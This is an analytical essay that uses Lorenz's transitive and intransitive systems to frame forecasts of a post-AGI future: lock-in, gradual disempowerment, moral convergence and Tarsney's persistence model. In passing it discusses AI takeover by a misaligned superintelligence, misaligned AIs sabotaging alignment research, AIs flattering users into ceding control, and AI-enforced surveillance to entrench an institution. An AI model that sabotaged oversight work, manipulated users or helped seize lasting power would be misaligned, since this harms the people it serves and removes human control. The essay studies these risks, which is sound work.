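Lorenz called a system transitive if it has the same long-run statistics wherever it starts. Anyone who knows the forcing on such a system can in principle work out its climate. An intransitive system has several possible climates under the same forcing, and chance may decide which one it settles into and keeps forever.

An almost-intransitive system stays in one regime for a long time, though nothing obvious holds it there, and then switches to another. It is strictly transitive, because over unlimited time it visits all its regimes in fixed proportions. But someone who watched it for only a while would think it was intransitive.

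Lorenz knew of laboratory experiments in which researchers imitated the atmosphere with rotating pans of water and found both transitive and intransitive behaviour. He didn't know which kind of system the Earth was. One conjecture was that it is almost intransitive, with ice ages and the warm periods between them as its two climates. Very simple climate models couldn't settle the question, because changing one uncertain constant could turn a transitive model into an intransitive one.

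Long regimes help forecasters who start from the present state, since predicting more of the same will usually be right. Like slow ocean swings, they also support his conclusion that such predictability makes the effect of a forcing harder to estimate. If we can predict the next century from today's conditions, it must differ from the average century in some known way, which makes it an unrepresentative sample of the long run. To estimate the effect, a model run would have to outlast the regimes, but the large models of 1975 ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so simulating 10,000 years would have taken a century.

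### A ball and two valleys

A single equation is enough to show all this:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here *x* is the position of a ball in a landscape with two valleys, and *h* is a constant force that pushes it to the right. Small random shocks also move the ball. When *h* = 0, the valley floors are at −1 and +1, and the ridge between them is at 0.

Suppose the ball starts on the ridge and the shocks add up to about 0.1 over one unit of time. At first the forecaster knows its position well. After about 2.6 units it could be almost anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. By time 10, there is a 99.9% chance that it has settled into one of the valleys, where it wobbles by about 0.05. The two valleys are equally likely, so the forecaster can be nearly certain that the ball will be in a valley but has only a 50% chance of predicting which one.

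The forecast for time 10 is more certain than the one for time 2.6 in the sense that it leaves two small regions instead of a wide range. It is less certain when measured by standard deviation, which has grown to about 1 because the valleys are so far apart. The average position, 0, would be a poor prediction because the ball is almost never there.

A strong enough forcing leaves only one possible end state. Between −1 and 0 the landscape pulls the ball left, most strongly at −1/√3, where the pull is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If *h* is larger than that, the left-hand valley disappears and the ball ends up near 1.2 wherever it started, so the forcing alone is enough to predict the end state.

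With a weaker forcing, the starting point still matters. These are the chances that a ball starting on the ridge ends up on the right:

| Forcing *h* | Chance of the right-hand valley |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% |

A ball that starts at −1 under a forcing of 0.1 will stay on the left for trillions of units of time. So a forecaster who predicts an outcome because competition favours it must also show either that the pressure is strong enough to remove the alternatives or that the world is still close to the ridge.

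Whether the system is intransitive also depends on the size of the shocks. With *h* = 0 and shocks of 0.1, the ball would take about 10²² units on average to cross the ridge, so the system is intransitive in practice. With shocks of 0.3, the ball crosses about every 1,150 units, so the system is almost intransitive.

In that noisier version, a forcing of 0.02 raises the share of time the ball spends on the right from 50% to about 70%, and its long-run average position from 0 to about 0.4. A researcher who watched for only 100 time units would probably see no crossing and would find that the forcing had moved the ball by about 0.01, underestimating the long-run effect by a factor of 40.

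### Five views of the long run

Writers on the distant future disagree about which case humanity is in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, set out five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years. They don't use Lorenz's terms, but the claims fit them fairly well:

| Claim | Lorenz's case | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years | Transitive | The risk per century stays level or rises, whatever precautions people take |
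| Darwinian pressure will make life spread through the stars and evolve to reproduce as much as possible | Transitive | Groups that spend resources on anything besides growth keep losing, and no alliance can stop this |
| Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal | Transitive | Minds with very different starting values come to agree, and act on what they agree on |
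| It will never be possible to predict the next 1,000 years of choices | Almost intransitive, with short regimes | Even institutions designed to last keep breaking down or changing their aims |
| Many different futures could be stable, and early events will select one | Intransitive | Institutions with different aims can all last, and competition doesn't favour one of them |

The claim that the future will stay unpredictable fits Lorenz's three cases least well. All three assume that the rules stay fixed, so even a system that never settles has long-run averages. If people keep inventing new ways to live, there may be no such averages, and then none of the cases applies.

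The extinction claim depends less on today's risk than on whether the risk falls. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would have only a 0.005% chance of lasting a million years. If the risk started at 0.1% and each century's risk was 99% of the previous century's, the chance would be about 90%. Humanity's long past is evidence that natural risks are low, but it provides little evidence about dangers that people create.

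Darwinian expansion depends on how much caring about anything besides growth slows a group down. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records the researcher Joe Carlsmith's point that values can act as a tax, for example when a moral rule forbids a profitable action. Even a small tax adds up. If two groups start out equal and one grows 1% a year more slowly, the slower one will have less than 1% of the total after 500 years.

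Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, which could remove this pressure because kind values would then be little disadvantage. The pressure could also end if one group became powerful enough to stop the race. Having fewer competitors may help as well. At the same workshop, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which an equilibrium that maintains welfare exists when there are only two states.

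Finnveden and colleagues use probability to argue against permanent unpredictability. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. Like the earlier half-life example, this assumes that the change is permanent and that its yearly chance doesn't decline toward zero. Even then, the argument can't be used to predict which state society will enter.

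Their main claim is that AGI would make many different futures stable, because institutions could use it to preserve their aims. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they accept that one could reasonably argue that extinction, Darwinian expansion or moral convergence is probable. These views are consistent, because many futures could be stable even if one of them is far more likely to occur than the rest.

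### States that last and states that attract

The existence of several stable futures is central to longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. A natural objection is that the effects of our actions fade over time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions.

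Their answer relies on what they call persistent states. A persistent state is a set of possible conditions of the world. Once the world enters one, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. Suppose there are at least two persistent states, one much better than the other, and the world isn't in either yet but might soon enter one. Then an action that changes the odds between them has effects that last as long as the states do.

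The effect of a push on the ball depends heavily on when it happens. Pushing the ball 0.05 to the right while it is on the ridge raises its chance of ending up in the right-hand valley from 50% to 76%. If the ball is in the left-hand valley, the displacement from the same push shrinks to less than 0.001 within two units of time.

Greaves and MacAskill's main examples are human extinction and a world under the permanent control of a superintelligence. The superintelligence might have taken over by itself, or an authoritarian leader might have built it to carry on his ideology. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

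An early draft by Greaves and MacAskill used the term "attractor states" instead. However, an attractor draws the world in, while a persistent state only has to be hard to leave, like a pit with steep sides in the middle of a flat field. Extinction is persistent, but this alone gives no reason to expect it. To predict that the world will end up in a persistent state, a forecaster must also show that something pushes it there, or that the world will keep changing for long enough to reach that state by chance.

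Greaves and MacAskill don't need such a prediction. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that one can consider effects on the far future without forecasting what will happen in it, and that the world could enter some of these states quite soon. Their argument works best when the outcome is hard to forecast, because if the world had only one possible end state, nobody could change where it ended up.

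### Whether moral reflection leads to one place

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine the claim about moral convergence in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable, coming to want it and bringing it about, which would mean that it hardly matters who takes power.

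Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. They are asking about futures at least half as valuable as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and they think few possible futures meet that standard. Convergence would lead to such a future only if most people with power reached the same moral view, the view was correct, and they were motivated to act on it.

Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and most countries have turned against slavery. The optimists can cite this agreement, but people can agree on health and wealth without sharing any final aim, because both are useful for nearly any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, a life designed for the most pleasure may be very different from one designed to satisfy the most preferences.

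Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how reflection could make people's moral views diverge by imagining two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. The two are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill also model moral views as random walks, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

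This model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, which is the point in dispute. If there is a moral truth that careful thinkers tend to find, the distance between them would level off or shrink, as it does between pendulums that start at different angles.

Past moral progress would be evidence of such a pull if it had no other good explanation, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone differently if, for example, China had industrialised first. They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or people may simply have conformed. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove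 of it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly concludes that growing agreement can't support objective moral facts without a real history of how the agreement came about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that people may not converge on one morality, whether or not moral facts exist. If moral facts exist, the correct morality may seem so strange that people refuse to learn it or don't care to follow it. If they don't, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had.

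The argument about a world without moral facts is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on predicting anyone's motives. The other argument depends on how people would respond to advisers far wiser than any human, and nobody has evidence about that yet. Both arguments also assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one. If the range is wide, people could disagree about a great deal and still reach one of those futures.

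Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade. Environmentalists might keep the Earth as it is, while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. But the terms of the deal would depend on how much each group owned when it bargained, and some groups might use threats. Trade could therefore lead to many outcomes, depending on what happened earlier.

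### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an end state the world could drift into without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order.

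Kulveit and colleagues, like Barnett and colleagues, expect competition to push people out once AI does all their work better. Economies, governments and cultures would have less reason to serve people, and people's loss of influence over one could weaken their influence over the others. Companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying, for example. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would be relying on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if people were rich for a time.

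They support this with the example of states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But they also say it is hard to recognise how much a society's need for people matters, because we have never seen a society without it. This is Lorenz's problem of the unrepresentative sample, and it means that democracy's survival so far is little reassurance and that past trends are a poor guide to how strong the new pressures would be.

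In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the account contains only feedback that makes things worse. People who see that they are losing influence would organise, protest and pass laws, and the future might branch, reverse or jump as a result.

This disagreement depends on whether people who lose influence also lose the ability to resist. Suppose people lose 5% of their remaining influence every year, but their resistance wins back 2% of whatever they have lost so far. Their influence then falls to about 29% of its original level and stays there. But if resisting requires influence, so that people with half their original influence can resist only half as well, their influence falls to zero with the same two percentages. Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in the model, but Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI would weaken people's ability to resist,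 for instance by helping governments predict and prevent protests.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People may stop earning wages, but some of them will still own the companies and the computers. If their AIs are aligned, these owners can ask for honest advice and learn that they are about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal with each other. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small elite. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

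Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Davidson himself describes a more worrying version, in which hundreds of firms compete to sell AIs that flatter their users, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control.

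He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers would set millions of AIs to work on alignment, and he suggests there may be "two basins of attraction". Fairly well-aligned AIs would make their successors better aligned, while badly misaligned ones would make little progress or sabotage the work. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay somewhere in between, which would be unstable if he is right.

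Even if people lost most of their influence, the loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes this distinction. Establishing that an end state is irreversible requires showing that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a narrower version of the problem, in which people lose skills by delegating work to AI. As long as AI is less capable than the best humans, the model has two stable end states. In one, people keep all their skills and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skills. Once AI catches up, only the second remains, just as a strong forcing removes one of the two valleys. In simulations with random variation, skills collapsed before AI caught up. The average skill level was 0.59 out of 1 when AI was 85% as capable as human experts, and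 0.16 when it was 90% as capable.

The data behind this model, mainly school mathematics scores from 15 countries, show only mild changes, so the sudden collapse comes from the equations. Park and colleagues also call the loss nearly irreversible and estimate a recovery time of about 100/α, where α is the speed of learning. But if all delegation stops, their equation gives a time of only about 4.6/α for skills to return from zero to half their maximum. People in the model don't recover their skills because they keep delegating as long as AI is better than they are. A law or an agreement could in principle change that, so the model doesn't show whether competition would let them stop.

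### Knowing the list without knowing which

Kulveit and colleagues expect everyone to lose influence, whereas Davidson expects a few people to keep it. Both expect that once AI can do nearly all work, ordinary people won't keep today's level of influence by default. This shared forecast is more reliable than either specific one, because an argument that shifts probability from one outcome to the other doesn't change the probability that ordinary people lose influence.

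Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20% and 15% to four possible states of the world in 2200. The forecast that one of the four will occur has a 95% chance of being right, while a forecast of the most likely state has only a 35% chance. Another forecaster could rank the four in the opposite order and still agree on the 95%.

A list of possible end states is informative only if it leaves out something that could plausibly happen. For example, the forecast "Power will belong to AIs or to a small elite" leaves out a world in which many groups of people and AIs share power, so evidence that such a world could last would count against the forecast.

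An average can also hide how many outcomes a forecaster has in mind. MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. That could mean a small chance of a wonderful future and a large chance of a nearly worthless one, or a mediocre future for certain. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines Dichotomy as the claim that the future will almost certainly have close to zero value or one specific, very high value. People who accept Dichotomy make a strong forecast about which outcomes are plausible, even if they have no idea which of the two will occur.

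The list of end states may also be incomplete. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announces a workshop for May 2026, still leaves open what good stable states we might hope to reach. If researchers have spent more time describing bad end states than looking for good ones, a list with few good ones is weak evidence that few exist.

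## Lock-in: when an early event settles the long run

If the world could end up in any of several stable states, some event has to determine which. Writers on the far future call such an event lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an event locks in a feature of the long-run future if that feature is notably uncertain before the event and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

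Uncertainty here means that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict details such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. So a discovery that only tells us what was going to happen anyway doesn't lock anything in. Human extinction does, because it is irreversible. Settlers leaving Earth in different directions would also lock something in if nobody could ever again get all the groups to agree.

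William MacAskill considers this the best definition available, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he explains why he prefers a different term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas he also worries about rulers who could change society but never choose to. The term also suggests that society stops changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after someone built superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still matter forever.

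MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the future to be. He treats lock-in as a strong case of this, with no sharp line between the two.

### What lock-in does to a forecast

Suppose two countries are competing to write a constitution for the whole world in 2040. The winner's constitution has a 90% chance of being in force in 2500, and a 10% chance of having been replaced by the loser's. A forecaster in 2041 can be 90% sure whose constitution the world will have in 2500. A forecaster in 2030 who gives the first country a 70% chance of winning can be only 66% sure that its constitution will be in force in 2500 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), slightly less sure than they are that it will win in 2040.

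Lock-in therefore makes the distant future predictable once it has happened. Until then, the distant future depends on the kind of near-term detail that is hardest to forecast, such as which company or country is ahead in a particular year. Those details stop mattering in the climate case, but with lock-in they matter more and more.

MacAskill's personal estimate is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviation would fall by only about 18%. The one-third estimate could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or near-certainty that it settles a third of what is now uncertain. Either way, someone who knew exactly how the century would turn out would still face, on average,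 two thirds of today's variance.

### Possible, likely, and in whose favour

A forecast about lock-in can mean that it will be possible, that it will happen, or that it will preserve a particular set of values. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that lock-in will be possible, a 50% chance that it will happen if it is possible, and a 40% chance that it will preserve liberal democracy if it happens. The forecaster should then give lock-in a 35% chance, and lock-in that preserves liberal democracy a 14% chance.

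*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is possible. Its most confident claim is that people could build a society that lasted for millions of years on Earth, because such a society could stop changing. Leaving aside aliens, it also argues that it is more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, and that a probability of at least 20% is fairly well supported.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

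Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Rulers like him faced foreign armies and depended on soldiers, officials and successors who had their own aims. Finnveden and colleagues think a future institution could use AGI to avoid most of these problems.

It would begin by storing its values in a form that can answer questions, such as an AI that had spent years learning what a constitution's drafters meant, or digital copies of the drafters' brains. People could then ask about technologies the drafters had never heard of, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

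Because the AI is digital, the institution can keep an exact record of it. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies has a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and the majority of five has a 0.001% chance. Regular checks would let the institution repair bad copies before errors built up.

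An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies all over the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the sky with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops, but AIs running on nuclear power could survive that.

A perfect record doesn't stop the AIs that do the daily work from changing as they learn. Before an important decision, the institution could therefore reload the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could frequently reset working AIs to an earlier, well-tested version, and have other AIs supervise any that needed long experience to do their jobs.

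Finally, the institution would need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has unchallenged military and economic dominance, and that loyal AIs do all the essential work. Many coups succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside, which loyal AIs would not do.

At the extreme, a separate AI could watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. That comes to about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion for the whole world, which is several times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

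Error correction and spare copies work for any software, whatever its goals. The other steps assume that people have solved alignment. The AI that interprets the constitution must share its drafters' goals, and the AIs that supervise others and enforce the rules must be loyal to the constitution. If the original AI had the wrong goals, reloading it would restore those same goals.

Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the alignment problem is easier than the usual one, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could afford slow, expensive methods. They suspect people could solve it given enough time. They expect AIs with the wrong goals to end up in charge if people fail, so failure probably wouldn't mean a return to ordinary politics.

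### Whether history will settle down

Human societies have never stopped changing, which is a reason to doubt that lock-in will happen. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in a single slot. The comparison supports predicting that the ball will stop, but not where. We understand friction and have watched many spins, so we know the ball will stop. There has been only one human history, so MacAskill has to show that something will slow it as friction slows the ball.

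He suggests several candidates. Rulers might stop dying. People might choose the values of the next generation, most of whom would be AIs. New inventions would stop disrupting society once there was nothing important left to invent. And star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them permanently. This would lock in the first division of space even if nobody ruled the world or intended this result.

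Some of these changes may matter less than expected. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that if dictators did not age, they would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

MacAskill adds that an institution could last indefinitely even if it were secure for only a short time at first. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which take about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing 20, which take about ten million. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

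Someone would probably try to bring about lock-in. Leaders have often clung to power and suppressed rival beliefs, and MacAskill expects they would do so again with better tools. AGI might also cause centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, and then even leaders who cared only about their own lifetimes would want a much more stable world.

This still leaves open whose values would last. MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have shaped the far future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow enforce liberal ideas. Nobody could have predicted that in 1787, and a forecaster today would first have to predict who will win the race.

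### If competition continues

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most of what has unsettled past societies, including the deaths of leaders, generational turnover, natural disasters, and governments' limited ability to monitor and control events. He is less sure about competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad.

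Karnofsky reports receiving this criticism on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. In his account, rivalry continues and the population grows until the world is full of beings who have to work almost constantly just to survive. Karnofsky points out that this would also make the long run predictable in an important way, as Darwinian expansion would. Evidence that rivalry will last therefore counts against lock-in of a winner's values but in favour of another kind of long-range forecast.

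Karnofsky gives three reasons why rivalry might end. A developer a few months ahead in advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might agree to divide the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't claim to know whether any of these will happen, and he also allows that people might deliberately keep the world open and unpredictable.

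### Drift and outside shocks

Even without rivals, an institution's AIs might gradually change their values. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AIs do too, learning something new could shift their values, and error correction wouldn't detect the shift because the computer would be working correctly.

A majority vote among AIs helps only if they drift independently. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of drifting on some question. With nine independent AIs, the chance that most of them drift is 0.09%. But nine copies of the same AI may all find the same argument persuasive, in which case a vote among them is no safer than relying on one.

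The institution could respond by keeping its AIs away from troublesome arguments, or even by stopping all work in philosophy or halting technical progress. Finnveden and colleagues think one of these defences would probably work, though they can't rule out every source of drift. An institution that halted progress might never learn how to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Halting progress would also be risky if any rival kept going, so this defence relies on the institution's dominance.

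Finnveden and colleagues think a long-lasting order would most likely end because the institution met aliens who were already stronger than it. They are also cautious about physics, because a trillion-year forecast assumes that the universe holds no nasty surprises, and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. Hacking is a more familiar danger, and it might do more damage in a world with a single centre of power than in a divided one.

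### How long a difference lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney combines all such threats in one number. Tarsney wanted to know whether people can affect the far future predictably enough for those effects to guide their decisions today. Predictably affecting the future is harder than forecasting it correctly. In a draft of the same paper, Tarsney (2019) notes that anyone can predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, and that this prediction is easy for roughly the same reason that nobody can do much to change the outcome.

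His model begins with someone who puts the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in. The difference lasts until an event makes the earlier choice irrelevant, which can happen by destroying what the person achieved or by bringing about the same result without them. If the person prevented human extinction, for example, a later catastrophe could still cause it, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place anyway.

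MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If that never happened, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

In Tarsney's model these events arrive at a constant average rate of *r* per year, so:

chance that the difference survives to time *t* = e^(−*rt*)

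half-life of the difference = 0.693 / *r*

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives. The other is to reduce the risk of extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that this raises humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by two in 100 trillion. In the model, people then spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The table counts time from the end of those 1,000 years, and its last column comes from Tarsney's results.

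| *r* per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Value compared with the supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 690 years | 0.005% | Almost zero | 0.0003 times |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 37% | Almost zero | 3.3 times |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 90% | 0.005% | 33,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 years | 99% | 37% | 47 million times |

The two grants are equally valuable when *r* is about 0.000135, a half-life of about 5,100 years. Between the second and third rows, *r* falls tenfold and the value rises ten-thousandfold, because the number of stars people have reached grows with the cube of time and the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴.

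The threshold for *r* also depends on other assumptions. If people never leave the solar system, reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, a half-life of more than about 58 million years. But if the money reduced the risk 5,000 times as much, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as Earth does today, *r* could be as high as 0.006, a half-life of little more than a century.

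Tarsney doesn't choose a value for *r*, which he considers the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate. He is reasonably confident that it is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out negligibly small values.

Replacing the uncertain *r* with its average would be a mistake. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.01 or one in a million. The chance that a difference lasts 10,000 years is then about 50%, but using the average rate of about 0.005 would make it practically zero. If the difference has already lasted 1,000 years, *r* is almost certainly the lower of the two.

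Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or less. That alone makes the grant to prevent extinction at least 47 times as valuable as the supplements. He is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities, and thinks it may make more sense to plan for thousands or millions of years than for billions.

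A huge benefit can justify a donation despite a low probability, but it doesn't make a forecast more likely to be right. If *r* is 0.001, knowing who won an early contest barely helps a forecaster predict the world 10,000 years later, however much is at stake.

Tarsney also suspects that *r* is higher for changes to values and institutions than for extinction, because later generations could undo such changes or make them anyway. A type of regime that lasts a century on average has an *r* of 0.01. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *r* would have to be about one in ten million, or 100,000 times lower. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could make a rate that low possible, but no institution has come close to it.

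### Settling on a false belief

Beliefs might also become permanent without anyone planning it. Qiu, He and colleagues suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that chatbots could cause this by learning people's beliefs and repeating them back. People may take the repetition as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the chatbot then learns from their strengthened beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result, and people then update their beliefs without realising that the report already includes their own opinions. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means full trust. The group settles permanently on a false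 value if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes on each trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, old evidence fades and new measurements correct the group's mistakes. If it is 1.1, the weight of the first measurements grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 trips, and later ones can't outweigh them. With 100 people and one AI, lock-in occurs if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

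In this model, any value that isn't exactly right is "false". If 100 people make independent errors of about ten units in their first measurements, the average will be off by only about one unit. The group could therefore become permanently overconfident in a belief that is nearly true. The outcome would be worse if everyone started with the same bias.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave these agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", a copy of the same model that had summarised all their opinions. On every subject the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range.

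A simulation like this can show that a feedback loop could be enough to eliminate disagreement, but not how likely that is among people. All the agents ran on the same language model, followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence about the world. Some of the agreement may come from the language model's biases, which could be tested by giving the agents an authority that doesn't learn from them. The simulation also can't give a realistic value of *r*, because it includes no rival chatbots, new generations, or facts that contradict the agents' shared belief.

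Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when a new version of the model replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A year of data also can't show whether the lost variety would come back.

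## When the outside conditions or the model are wrong

In the earlier examples, the half-life was exactly ten years and the climate warmed by exactly 0.02 degrees a year. Real forecasters have to estimate such figures, and errors in them usually matter more the further ahead they forecast. Forecasters may also be wrong about what kind of process they are forecasting. Climate scientists have measured how much of their uncertainty comes from these sources, which makes climate a useful comparison for AI.

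### Where the uncertainty in climate projections comes from

In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton separated three kinds of uncertainty in simulations of the 21st century from 15 climate models, run under three scenarios for future emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and measured internal variability, the ups and downs that the climate produces by itself, from how far the simulation departed from its curve. They measured model uncertainty from the spread between models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty from the gap between the averages for different scenarios.

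For global average temperature, internal variability matters mainly in the first decade or so. Disagreement between models is then the largest source of uncertainty for several decades, and by the end of the century the choice of scenario matters most. In a small region such as the British Isles, internal variability stays important for longer.

The total uncertainty in degrees keeps growing with lead time, but as a share of the expected warming it is smallest some decades ahead. That is well beyond the difficult years around year six in Branstator and Teng's ocean runs, but well before 2100. Before then, the warming is still small compared with the uncertainty, and afterwards the scenarios spread apart.

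The scenario part is also the hardest to measure. Hawkins and Sutton gave their three scenarios equal weight because nobody had worked out how likely each one was. Adding a more extreme fourth scenario would have increased the total uncertainty, even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested how much wrong forcings had harmed 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the warming that thermometers later recorded. When the researchers instead compared the warming per unit of forcing, which corrects for wrong guesses about emissions, 14 were consistent.

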